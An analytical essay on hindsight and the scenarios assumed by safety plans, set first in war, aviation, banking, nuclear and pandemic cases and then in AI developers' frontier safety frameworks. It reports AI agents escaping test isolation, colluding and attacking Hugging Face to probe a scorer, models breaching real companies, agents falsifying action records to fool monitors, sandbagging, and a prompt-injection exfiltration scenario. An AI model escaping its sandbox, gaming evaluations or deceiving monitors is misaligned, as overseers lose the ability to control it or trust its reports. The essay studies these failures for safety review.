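Prételat's 1938 exercise is the best evidence here on French war plans, because he estimated the timing of the German advance two years before it happened. It supports the view that French commanders had good reason to doubt their assumption of a slow attack on the Meuse. Gamelin still had some grounds for misjudging the route, because until February 1940 the Germans planned to put their main weight roughly where he expected it. If they had attacked that January, historians might now admire his foresight. Georges's objection holds whatever the route, because he criticised the plan for leaving too little in reserve if the guess was wrong.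 The case about 1914 is weaker, since armies with the same belief in the offensive also ended up on the winning side.

Even allowing for hindsight, it is fair to conclude that crews had no instructions for dealing with hijackers who meant to die, although FAA analysts had written about them before the September 11 attacks. The evidence doesn't support the broader claim that officials should have seen the plot coming, because nobody has established how many of the FAA's several hundred threat files looked equally credible. A list of failures that starts in 2001 also leaves out earlier hijackings in which cooperating with the hijackers probably saved lives.

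The Senior Supervisors Group compared banks that lost heavily with banks that did not, so its finding that the better performers used several risk measures draws on successes as well as failures. But its members already knew which banks had done well when they asked about their methods. The warning that shared models would make banks sell together is less exposed to hindsight, because Daníelsson and his colleagues published it in 2001, before the crisis. The claim that value-at-risk (VaR) models caused the crisis fails, since both groups included banks that used them.

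Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) is poor evidence that leaving a scenario out of stress tests causes banks to fail. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation put banks' unrealised losses on securities at about $620 billion at the end of 2022, and all but a handful of those banks survived the following year. SVB stood out more for its uninsured depositors than for its exposure to rising rates. The narrower finding that the Federal Reserve rarely tested for rising rates is sound, because it rests on the scenarios for every year, not just those before a failure.

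Of the lessons drawn from Fukushima Daiichi, the argument for cheap precautions is the strongest, because it rests on TEPCO's own 2008 calculation and would hold even if the forecast behind that calculation was wrong. Onagawa and Tokai Daini support it, but three plants are a small sample, and each stood on different ground. The claim that TEPCO should have expected a 15.5 m wave is not justified, since TEPCO's figure came close to that height partly by coincidence.

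The Global Health Security Index avoids selection on the outcome because its makers published their scores before the COVID-19 pandemic, so the conclusion that its ranking was a poor forecast for the richest countries is fairly secure. It is much less certain that the United Kingdom did badly because its officials had prepared for influenza. New Zealand had also planned for influenza, yet its government changed course in March 2020 and closed the border. South Korea's experience after its MERS reforms supports preparing for coronaviruses, but New Zealand's result suggests that a country, at least if it was an island, could start with the wrong scenario and do well if it dropped it quickly.

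## The scenarios assumed in AI safety frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI, two American companies that build some of the most capable AI models, published their first plans for dangerous models in 2023. The plans are public and dated, so readers can see what the companies expected before the accidents of July 2026. Knowing about the accidents will still affect which sentences readers notice.

Frontier safety frameworks are preparedness plans in which AI developers publish rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic (2023) issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September. It borrowed from biosafety levels, under which laboratories handle more dangerous germs with stricter precautions, and placed the models of the time at level 2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December and rated each model from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity,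 persuasion, the ability to act autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 organisations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, voluntarily promised to publish frameworks of their own (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

Anthropic and OpenAI designed their frameworks for catastrophes, which for Anthropic meant thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The breaches of July 2026 did far less harm. They resemble the flood at Blayais more than the one at Fukushima Daiichi, because they tested some of the scenario assumptions without causing a disaster.

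### What the first frameworks assumed

Most of the safeguards took effect when a company released a model. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, but could keep developing one that scored high. A model too dangerous for customers could therefore stay in use inside the company, behind tighter security. The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before release, but before and during training only "as appropriate". Anthropic listed risks that come from merely possessing a model, but its precautions against these were mainly aimed at preventing theft. It thought a level 3 model "unlikely to overcome even simple security measures" meant to stop it from stealing its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

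OpenAI and Anthropic mostly expected a human to cause the harm. OpenAI defined many of its risk levels by how much a model would help someone. A model that let hackers do key tasks in half the time was a medium risk, and one that let a person with basic training create a biological threat was a high risk. Anthropic expected terrorists and criminal hackers to benefit first. This focus on human misuse was sensible in 2023, when people used models mainly to answer questions. Both companies also considered harm that models might cause on their own. Anthropic named models that act against their designers' wishes as a second source of catastrophe, and OpenAI wanted "dependable evidence" that a model at the critical level would not begin tasks of that risk level unless told to.

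Both companies relied on test scores to detect the danger in time. Anthropic would test a model whenever its effective computing power, a measure of training effort that also counts better methods, had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It set the alarm at one-sixth of the effective computing power expected to make a model dangerous. A model that just missed the alarm in one test would have at most four times the computing power by the next, still short of the danger by a factor of 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5. That margin allows for improvement between tests, but it doesn't protect against harm a model does during a test.

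Anthropic and OpenAI both expected to notice trouble in time to act. Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, and gave one officer the job of reporting to the board each quarter. At OpenAI, a team would report monthly, and the chief executive would make decisions that the board could overrule. OpenAI also had a fast track for emergencies and planned a safety drill at least once a year, but it called pausing "the last resort". Monthly and quarterly reports suit a danger that grows about as slowly as a training run. French officers made a similar assumption about pace when they allowed more than a week for the Germans to fight their way across the Meuse.

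In 2025, the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* cut the areas that the company tracked to three. OpenAI moved several other dangers, including long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in a test), into a separate category for research because they did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. OpenAI's planners had therefore considered models that work on their own for a long time and get round safeguards, but had put off tracking them.

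### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises, to measure how well several models could hack. It ran thousands of AI agents, which are copies of a model that use software tools to carry out long tasks autonomously. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the non-profit METR with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had contacted one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They got into its real systems and obtained some private data.

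The attack contradicted the assumptions about release and human misusers. A model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of it, and no human had told the model to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the behaviour partly to exercises that seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI adds that an earlier training run had reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating, which may have contributed.

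Many agents already had a shortcut to the answers. METR concluded that these agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI had run the exercises with fewer safeguards than its products have. Removing some safeguards makes sense, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. But a monitor that only watches does not change the score, and OpenAI did not run these exercises with its existing monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is probably generous, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to improve its detection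 of such behaviour. The outside investigators did not check the estimate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the Redwood researcher's own summary, lists the effectiveness of safeguards among the questions outside the investigators' agreement with OpenAI.

Some of the failure was poor execution. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

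Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own security alarm led the company to the agents. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they had already been revoked.

Even so, the main cause was a false assumption. Staff who followed every rule would still have run the exercises without the monitor, because OpenAI made it compulsory only afterwards. OpenAI had also tested the isolated environment, but the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered this as much a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits its makers' intentions) as of security.

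METR's outside investigation was brief, and OpenAI set its limits. Three researchers spent six days at the company, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential material from their report. Fortune (2026) drew attention to the narrow window, and agents had been sending one another unauthorised messages since May. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied on AI agents to read much of them, though they said the agents were often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It also admitted having in mind that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but stood by its conclusions.

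### Anthropic's tests on real companies

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reading transcripts of its own hacking tests on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. Anthropic reported that by the next day it had found three cases in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. PBS names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and dates the earliest cases to April.

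bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) quotes the company's explanation, a "configuration error" that left the tests connected to the open internet. Each model had a fictional scenario and a hidden piece of information to find. All three wrongly assumed that they were still in a simulation, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. An outside partner, Irregular, had been involved in the tests, but Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

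The problem here was mainly poor execution of a precaution testers already knew, which was to keep such exercises off the internet. With the right settings, these models would probably have harmed nobody. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, got out of an environment that had passed its checks.

Anthropic's failure to notice for about three months is harder to classify. The tests ran without the classifiers and monitoring that the company normally uses against misuse. In 2023 Anthropic promised to monitor internal use of level 3 models, including training and red-team exercises. Staff were to look out for "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions". Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so the promise may no longer have applied in 2026. If it did apply, Anthropic broke its own rule; otherwise, the company was relying on a single barrier, much as TEPCO relied on the height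 of its site.

### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI on a study published in September 2025. In one experimental OpenAI training run, the rate at which the model showed awareness that it was in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

Test awareness matters if it changes a model's behaviour. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of cases, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 9.8%, and if it recognises 20.6%, they will measure 7.9%, both fairly close to the true rate. If it recognises 90%, they will measure 1%, a tenth of the true rate. The error will also be larger if the model mainly recognises the tests for dangerous behaviour. The rise from 2% to 20.6% is therefore more worrying than the 20.6% itself, although a single training run is weak evidence of a general trend.

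Anthropic's three models made the opposite mistake of treating the real world as a test. Disguising tests better would make their results more trustworthy, but might also make it harder for a model to distinguish when its actions have real consequences.

Anthropic anticipated part of the problem in 2023, when it wrote that a misaligned level 4 model might conceal its capabilities in some tests, and that the abilities of many models working together could be hard to predict. But it left both problems to level 4, which it had not yet defined. For level 3, it counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. This helps to detect abilities that a model shows only some of the time, since a model with a 10% chance of success on each try would pass about 65% of the time, but a model could still hide an ability by deliberately failing all ten tries.

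No incident has yet disproved the assumption that tests will reveal the danger. In July, OpenAI's tests did reveal what its agents could do, but they also harmed Hugging Face.

### What the developers changed

Anthropic had already changed its framework before the July incidents. In the March 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It called version 3.0, of February 2026, "a comprehensive rewrite" in its announcement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

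The rewrite revised the assumption that a developer can stop the danger by pausing its own work. The old promise to pause had a real weakness, because a company that pauses alone does not stop its rivals. But the company also stood to lose money by keeping the promise, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason influenced the decision to drop it.

Both companies paused some work that summer anyway. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. It moved staff to security and safety work, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. Anthropic temporarily halted training and reorganised, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

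OpenAI also stopped treating a model under test as harmless. It now requires a monitor on any reinforcement learning run or evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to report a broken task or stop safely when they cannot finish one.

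These rules assume that the monitor reads accurate records. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had made the record of an action differ from the action. The trials were small, and the investigators found that agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. But agents that can falsify the record on purpose could mislead a monitor that relies on it.

The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the findings. METR had already documented dozens of others across the major AI companies. A shared log would let developers learn from one another's near misses. Anthropic did so in July only because OpenAI had made its own public.

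In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under a threshold, training continues until a test shows danger, whereas a safety case requires the developer to show safety first. Anthropic had sketched something similar for level 4 in 2023. The developer still has to decide which dangers the argument covers. TEPCO, for example, could have made a good safety case for Fukushima Daiichi against a 6 m tsunami, but it would not have covered the higher one that hit the plant in 2011.

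On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. If the Press Trust's account is right, OpenAI's isolation failed again despite the new controls, within a month of its August report, but this time the company stopped the run.

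## Checking an AI safety measure for the scenario it assumes

OpenAI tightened its rules only after the attack on Hugging Face had shown which assumptions were false. The lessons that hold up after allowing for hindsight suggest a way to look for such assumptions earlier. A developer, a regulator or an outsider could apply it to any safety measure, in this order:

1. Write down the scenario that the measure's designers had in mind, and where it came from.
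2. List what must be true for the measure to work.
3. For each item, name someone who could show that it is false, and what that person would lose by doing so.
4. Fix a bad outcome, suppose that it has happened despite the measure, and work backwards to find how.
5. Try the measure on a second scenario of a different kind.
6. Set a date for the next review, and list the events that would bring it forward.

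Planners outside AI have long used a similar method. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar asks them to look for assumptions that are load-bearing, meaning the plan fails without them, and vulnerable, meaning plausible events could make them false. They then choose signposts, events that would warn them an assumption is failing, and plan actions to keep it true and to limit the damage if it fails anyway. RAND's 2002 summary of the book traces many unwelcome surprises to an assumption that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making.

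Finding the assumption in a plan is often not enough to get the plan changed. Prételat in 1938 and TEPCO's engineers in 2008 both found the assumption, but their superiors kept the plans. Reviewers therefore ask what people stand to lose as well as what they know.

### Testing a model before release

Tests for dangerous capabilities are a good example because most frontier safety frameworks rely on them. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe the usual routine in *Declare and Justify*. Testers list the ways a model could cause harm, design safer or simpler proxy tasks to stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to do the proxy tasks. If it succeeds, the developer holds back the release or adds safeguards; otherwise, the developer treats the model as safe to release.

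In the original scenario, from the 2023 frameworks, a malicious person obtains a newly released model and uses an ability that testers could have seen beforehand. Six things must be true for the tests to prevent harm.

| What must be true | Who could show that it is false | What they might lose |
|---|---|---|
| The model does no harm before release | Staff who monitor the company's own systems | Fast research, if every internal run needs a monitor |
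| Testers have listed every serious danger | Outside specialists, such as virologists | Little, but they often get limited access |
| A model that fails the proxy task cannot do the real one | Researchers who run realistic trials | Months, if a trial delays the release |
| Testers have seen the model's best performance | Outside testers with deep access | The developer's permission to test the next model |
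| Customers use the model as the testers did | Product teams that add tools | Income from the new tools |
| Managers act on a bad result | Board members and safety staff | Their jobs, or the value of their shares |

Testers cannot ethically watch an amateur try to build a biological weapon with a model's help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that they can instead use a proxy task, such as checking whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model's failure on the proxy task supports a claim of safety only if every way of doing the dangerous task requires the skill being tested. Otherwise, the model can fail and still be dangerous.

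Passing the tests is stronger evidence that a model is safe when the tests catch a larger share of dangerous models. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous and that the tests never fail a harmless one. If they catch 80% of the dangerous models, 2.2% of the models that pass are dangerous. If they catch only 30%, 7.2% of the models that pass are dangerous, which is little better than the 10% before any testing. A developer could estimate the catch rate by hiding an ability in a model and seeing whether testers who have not been told find it.

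Barnett and Thiergart think developers can justify these assumptions more easily for human misuse than for models that act on their own. For misuse, testers only have to get more out of the model than future misusers will, and a developer can help by giving the testers a version without safety training. For a model acting on its own, testers have no such benchmark, so they have to get close to the limit of what the model can do, and nobody knows how to show that they have done so.

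The people in the table's middle column also need a chance of being heard. American bank supervisors expect banks to subject their models to "effective challenge". Nagaraj and Lee (2026) explain in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that challengers need the competence to find flaws, the incentive to look for them and the influence to get something changed. Outside testers of AI models often have the competence and the incentive but little influence.

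Testers may also see too little of the model. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes counting the hours that experts spend attacking a model, weighted by their access. An hour with the model's full internals counts as 1, and an hour through the public interface counts as 0.2, so 1,000 hours of testing from outside are worth 200 hours with full access. Mehta calls the weights placeholders, but they illustrate why a report that gives only total hours is incomplete without the testers' level of access.

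Competitors can challenge one another effectively if a regulator backs them. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect their plants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recounts that the institute once got a plant owner's chief executive fired by passing damaging information to the government regulator.

### Working back from the harm

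The bad outcome to assume is serious harm from a model that passed its tests. Engineers can search for its causes with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies to AI. Analysts name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that lead to them, map who controls what, and ask how each control action could become unsafe. Someone might fail to take the action, take it when it does harm, take it at the wrong time, or continue it for too long or not long enough.

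Here the control action is holding back a model. A developer might fail to hold it back because the tests missed something. The developer might also act too late, after its own staff have used the model for weeks, or lift the hold before the new safeguards work. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the same method to cases where people can no longer control an AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) adds that a loss can occur even when every part of a system works properly, so checking the parts individually is not enough.

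A reviewer can find at least five ways serious harm could still follow a pass. One is that the harm happens inside the company, before release. According to Mehta, internal uses often involve the most capable versions of a model and are among the least regulated. The reviewer would want to know when staff first gave the model tools and network access, and when testers first checked it for dangerous abilities. If the tests came later, staff spent the first weeks using a model nobody had checked. In some industries, regulation covers trials too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that an American aircraft maker needs a certificate before test-flying a new design, and that anyone building a test reactor must first file a safety analysis and a security plan.

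A model could also behave differently during testing, for example by doing badly on purpose. Testers can check for this by training the model briefly on the task. If its score jumps after a few examples, it probably had most of the ability already. Testers can also compare its behaviour in tests with records of how it does similar work in ordinary use.

Tools that someone adds later provide another route. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a model may present different risks once people connect it to more powerful tools or offer it to different users. Longer tasks matter too. Nagaraj and Lee write the chance of at least one harmful action in a task of T steps as

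1 − (1 − h)^T

where h is the chance of a harmful action at each step. If h is one in 10,000, the chance is 0.5% for a 50-step test and 4.9% for a 500-step job. The formula assumes that h stays the same, but a new tool will probably raise it. The evidence to ask for is a dated list of every tool, permission and group of users that the developer has added since the tests. Testers can also anticipate some of the additions. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises them to try foreseeable tools and extra training themselves, and *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating any result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

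Evidence is hardest to find about a danger that nobody tested for, but two teams can estimate how many dangers they have missed by listing them separately and comparing the lists. Suppose one team lists 20 dangers and the other lists 15, and ten are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's dangers, so if the teams worked independently, its 15 are probably about half of all the dangers, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five are missing. If only five dangers were on both lists, the estimated total would be 60, and the teams would have missed about 30. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate is probably too low, because experts who have read the same papers overlook the same things.

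Finally, a model can pass because somebody changed the threshold, much as Silicon Valley Bank changed its assumptions after a bad result. The reviewer can compare the dates of the thresholds and the test results, and ask who approved each exception.

At least one developer already works backwards from a catastrophic outcome, according to its framework as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The developer describes scenarios that would be enough to produce the outcome and tests whether its model would "uniquely enable" any of them. If the model would, the developer looks for further scenarios and for barriers that remain. If it would not, the developer concludes that nobody can use the model to bring about the catastrophe. That conclusion holds only if the scenarios include every way to reach the outcome. A model could also pass the "uniquely enable" test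 while making an attack much easier, if other tools could already help with that attack.

Nobody has the data to rank the five routes by probability, but a reviewer can ask which precautions would block several of them. Monitoring every use of the model, inside and outside the company, would help with internal harm, different behaviour under test and new tools. It would help less with a danger that nobody has thought of, because the people designing it would not know what to look for.

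### A second scenario and a review date

The second scenario should change who causes the harm, when and how, because a more severe version of the first would leave most of the assumptions untested. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page (prompt injection). A company's AI agent, running on a model released eight months earlier, reads the page and sends the company's customer records to the attacker. The model needed no dangerous ability, because sending files was one of the agent's normal tasks. The attacker never had an account with the developer. Testing for dangerous capabilities, however well done, would not have prevented this. The reviewer should record that the tests do not cover such cases, and that the company that gave the agent access to the records needs its own safety measure.

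The review also needs a schedule. Mehta suggests revising the rules for reporting AI risks at least once a year, with a faster procedure for new kinds of risk. A developer may release several models in a year, so a measure that applies to a particular model would be better reviewed before each major release, and at least every six months.

Some events should bring the date forward, including new tools, the first internal use with network access, and an accident at any developer. Whenever a model's reach changes, Mehta also wants a new estimate of the damage it could do. The estimate is the computing power used in training multiplied by scores for autonomy and reach. Connecting the same model to ten times as many systems therefore raises the estimate tenfold. A fully isolated model would score almost zero, so Mehta sets a minimum reach score for very capable models.

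A missed review should have a consequence, such as losing permission to use the model. Barnett and Thiergart go further, saying that regulators could halt the development of high-risk systems if developers cannot justify their assumptions. They also say that many of these assumptions cannot be well justified now, so a strict regulator would have to stop much of today's most advanced work. Some people would welcome that, but the rule would also give developers a reason to declare only the assumptions they can defend, so outsiders would have to check for omitted ones.

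The next reviewer will need to know which doubts the last one dismissed. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sorts objections by what they challenge. An objection might be that the claim is false because another team got the model to do the task, that the evidence is bad because testers used an outdated version of the model, or that the result is correct but doesn't show safety because customers will have better tools than the testers had. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a written record of each objection, its possible impact, and the reasons for keeping or dismissing it. If TEPCO had kept such a record for the 2002 earthquake forecast, later reviewers could have seen why the company had set the forecast aside.

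### How far the comparison with other industries goes

The method comes mostly from failures outside AI, and some of its steps work less well for AI, partly for lack of data. *Certified Safe* (2024) observes that drug regulators work with large samples and well-defined risks, which advanced AI does not offer. Testing cannot quickly supply the missing data. If a model takes no harmful action in 1,000 test runs, testers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%, assuming the tests resemble real use. A model that does a million tasks a day could therefore still do harm in about 3,000 of them.

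AI also changes quickly. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats clinical trials and civil aviation as useful examples, but notes that what an audit before release has to check keeps changing. People also disagree more about what to measure in an AI model than in a drug trial.

A capable model might adapt to a defence, as Schlieffen and al Qaeda did. The French war plans and the hijackings are therefore better guides here than Fukushima Daiichi, where the threat was a tsunami, which does not adapt. Nagaraj and Lee consider human attackers the main source of extreme losses from AI agents. Developers could keep some tests secret, but outsiders would then find it harder to check those tests.

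Losses in AI may also be harder to repair. A bank's capital can cover a trading loss because both are money, but Nagaraj and Lee point out that no reserve can bring back stolen data. Mehta, who adapts six mechanisms from the Basel III banking rules to AI, adds that AI has no central bank to rescue the system if the safeguards fail. Mehta also suggests that ratios and buffers might give false assurance, because they would look rigorous without the conditions that make them work in banking. Banks have gamed their own risk models, and the Basel rules now prevent those models from lowering a bank's capital requirement below 72.5% of the standard calculation, but AI has no standard calculation yet.

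Most published comparisons are with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. Critics object that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general technology, and that private companies develop it as software, which inspectors can hardly detect. Hatz replies that these differences can make the comparison useful, for instance by showing that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. She also reports the warning that nobody can rerun history to see what else might have happened, which applies to any argument from a single history.

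Some of the disagreement comes from comparing AI with different parts of nuclear history. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have pointed to the IAEA as a model for governing AI internationally. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues against treating AI like the spread of nuclear weapons. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) compares AI with nuclear power instead, and likens losing control of an AI system to a reactor meltdown. *AI Behind Closed Doors* prefers the rules for toxins, new chemicals and pesticides, because the harm from a test reactor usually stays local while a toxic chemical can spread through air and water. An AI model that copies itself or that millions of people use is more like the chemical. These arguments are about which set of rules to choose, so they matter less for a review that borrows only the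 habit of checking assumptions.

Other critics think that AI developers borrow too little from older industries. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI technologists are weakening the risk thresholds that analysts first set for nuclear systems during the Cold War. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, which published it, also faults AI companies for ignoring established safety protocols from other industries, according to the institute's *Related Press*. In an article summarised in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *When Code Isn't Law* (2024), Brian Judge, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell argue that regulators cannot audit AI systems against a specification as they can earlier technologies, but that the expert agencies of aviation and nuclear power are still worth adapting for AI.

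### The case for narrow measures

Even after so many narrow plans have failed, a reviewer has reason to prefer a measure against a specific scenario to one against everything, because the specific measure can be built and checked. An engineer can build a wall against a 6 m wave, and an inspector can measure it. A promise to manage all serious risks is too vague to build to or inspect, and nobody can say what would break it.

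*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer would list the main ways the model could help attackers and show that each is acceptable. The assumption that the list is complete is stated separately, so a reader can accept the tests and still doubt the list. That would be harder if the developer made only a general claim that the model is safe. According to Hatz, arms-control researchers have reached a similar view on military AI and tend to propose limits on specific capabilities, because inspectors have some chance of verifying them.

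Some narrow measures also keep working when the threat changes. Nagaraj and Lee argue that taking a dangerous option away from an AI agent, such as making irreversible payments, works however capable attackers become, while monitoring has to keep up with them. They conclude that no amount of monitoring can replace prevention where the harm is irreversible. That conclusion depends partly on their assumption that reviewers cannot catch such an action in time, which is reasonable for a payment that takes effect at once, but not for one that waits for a person to approve it.

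Narrow measures can also go out of date. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects early arguments for safety to rely on what models cannot do, and to fail as models improve. Developers will then have to show that a model with a dangerous ability will not use it to cause harm or help others do so, which is much harder to test. *Catastrophic Liability* warns that narrow rules can encourage companies to follow the procedure and stop thinking.

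These objections are good reasons to review narrow measures often and to state what they leave out. They are weaker reasons to switch to broad measures, because those also rest on assumptions, which are harder to find when the measure is vague. So pre-release testing is worth keeping, provided that developers describe a pass accurately. An auditor can check the claim that "testers with these tools could not get the model to do these tasks in March." That claim does not cover prompt injection or the tools the model will have in June.
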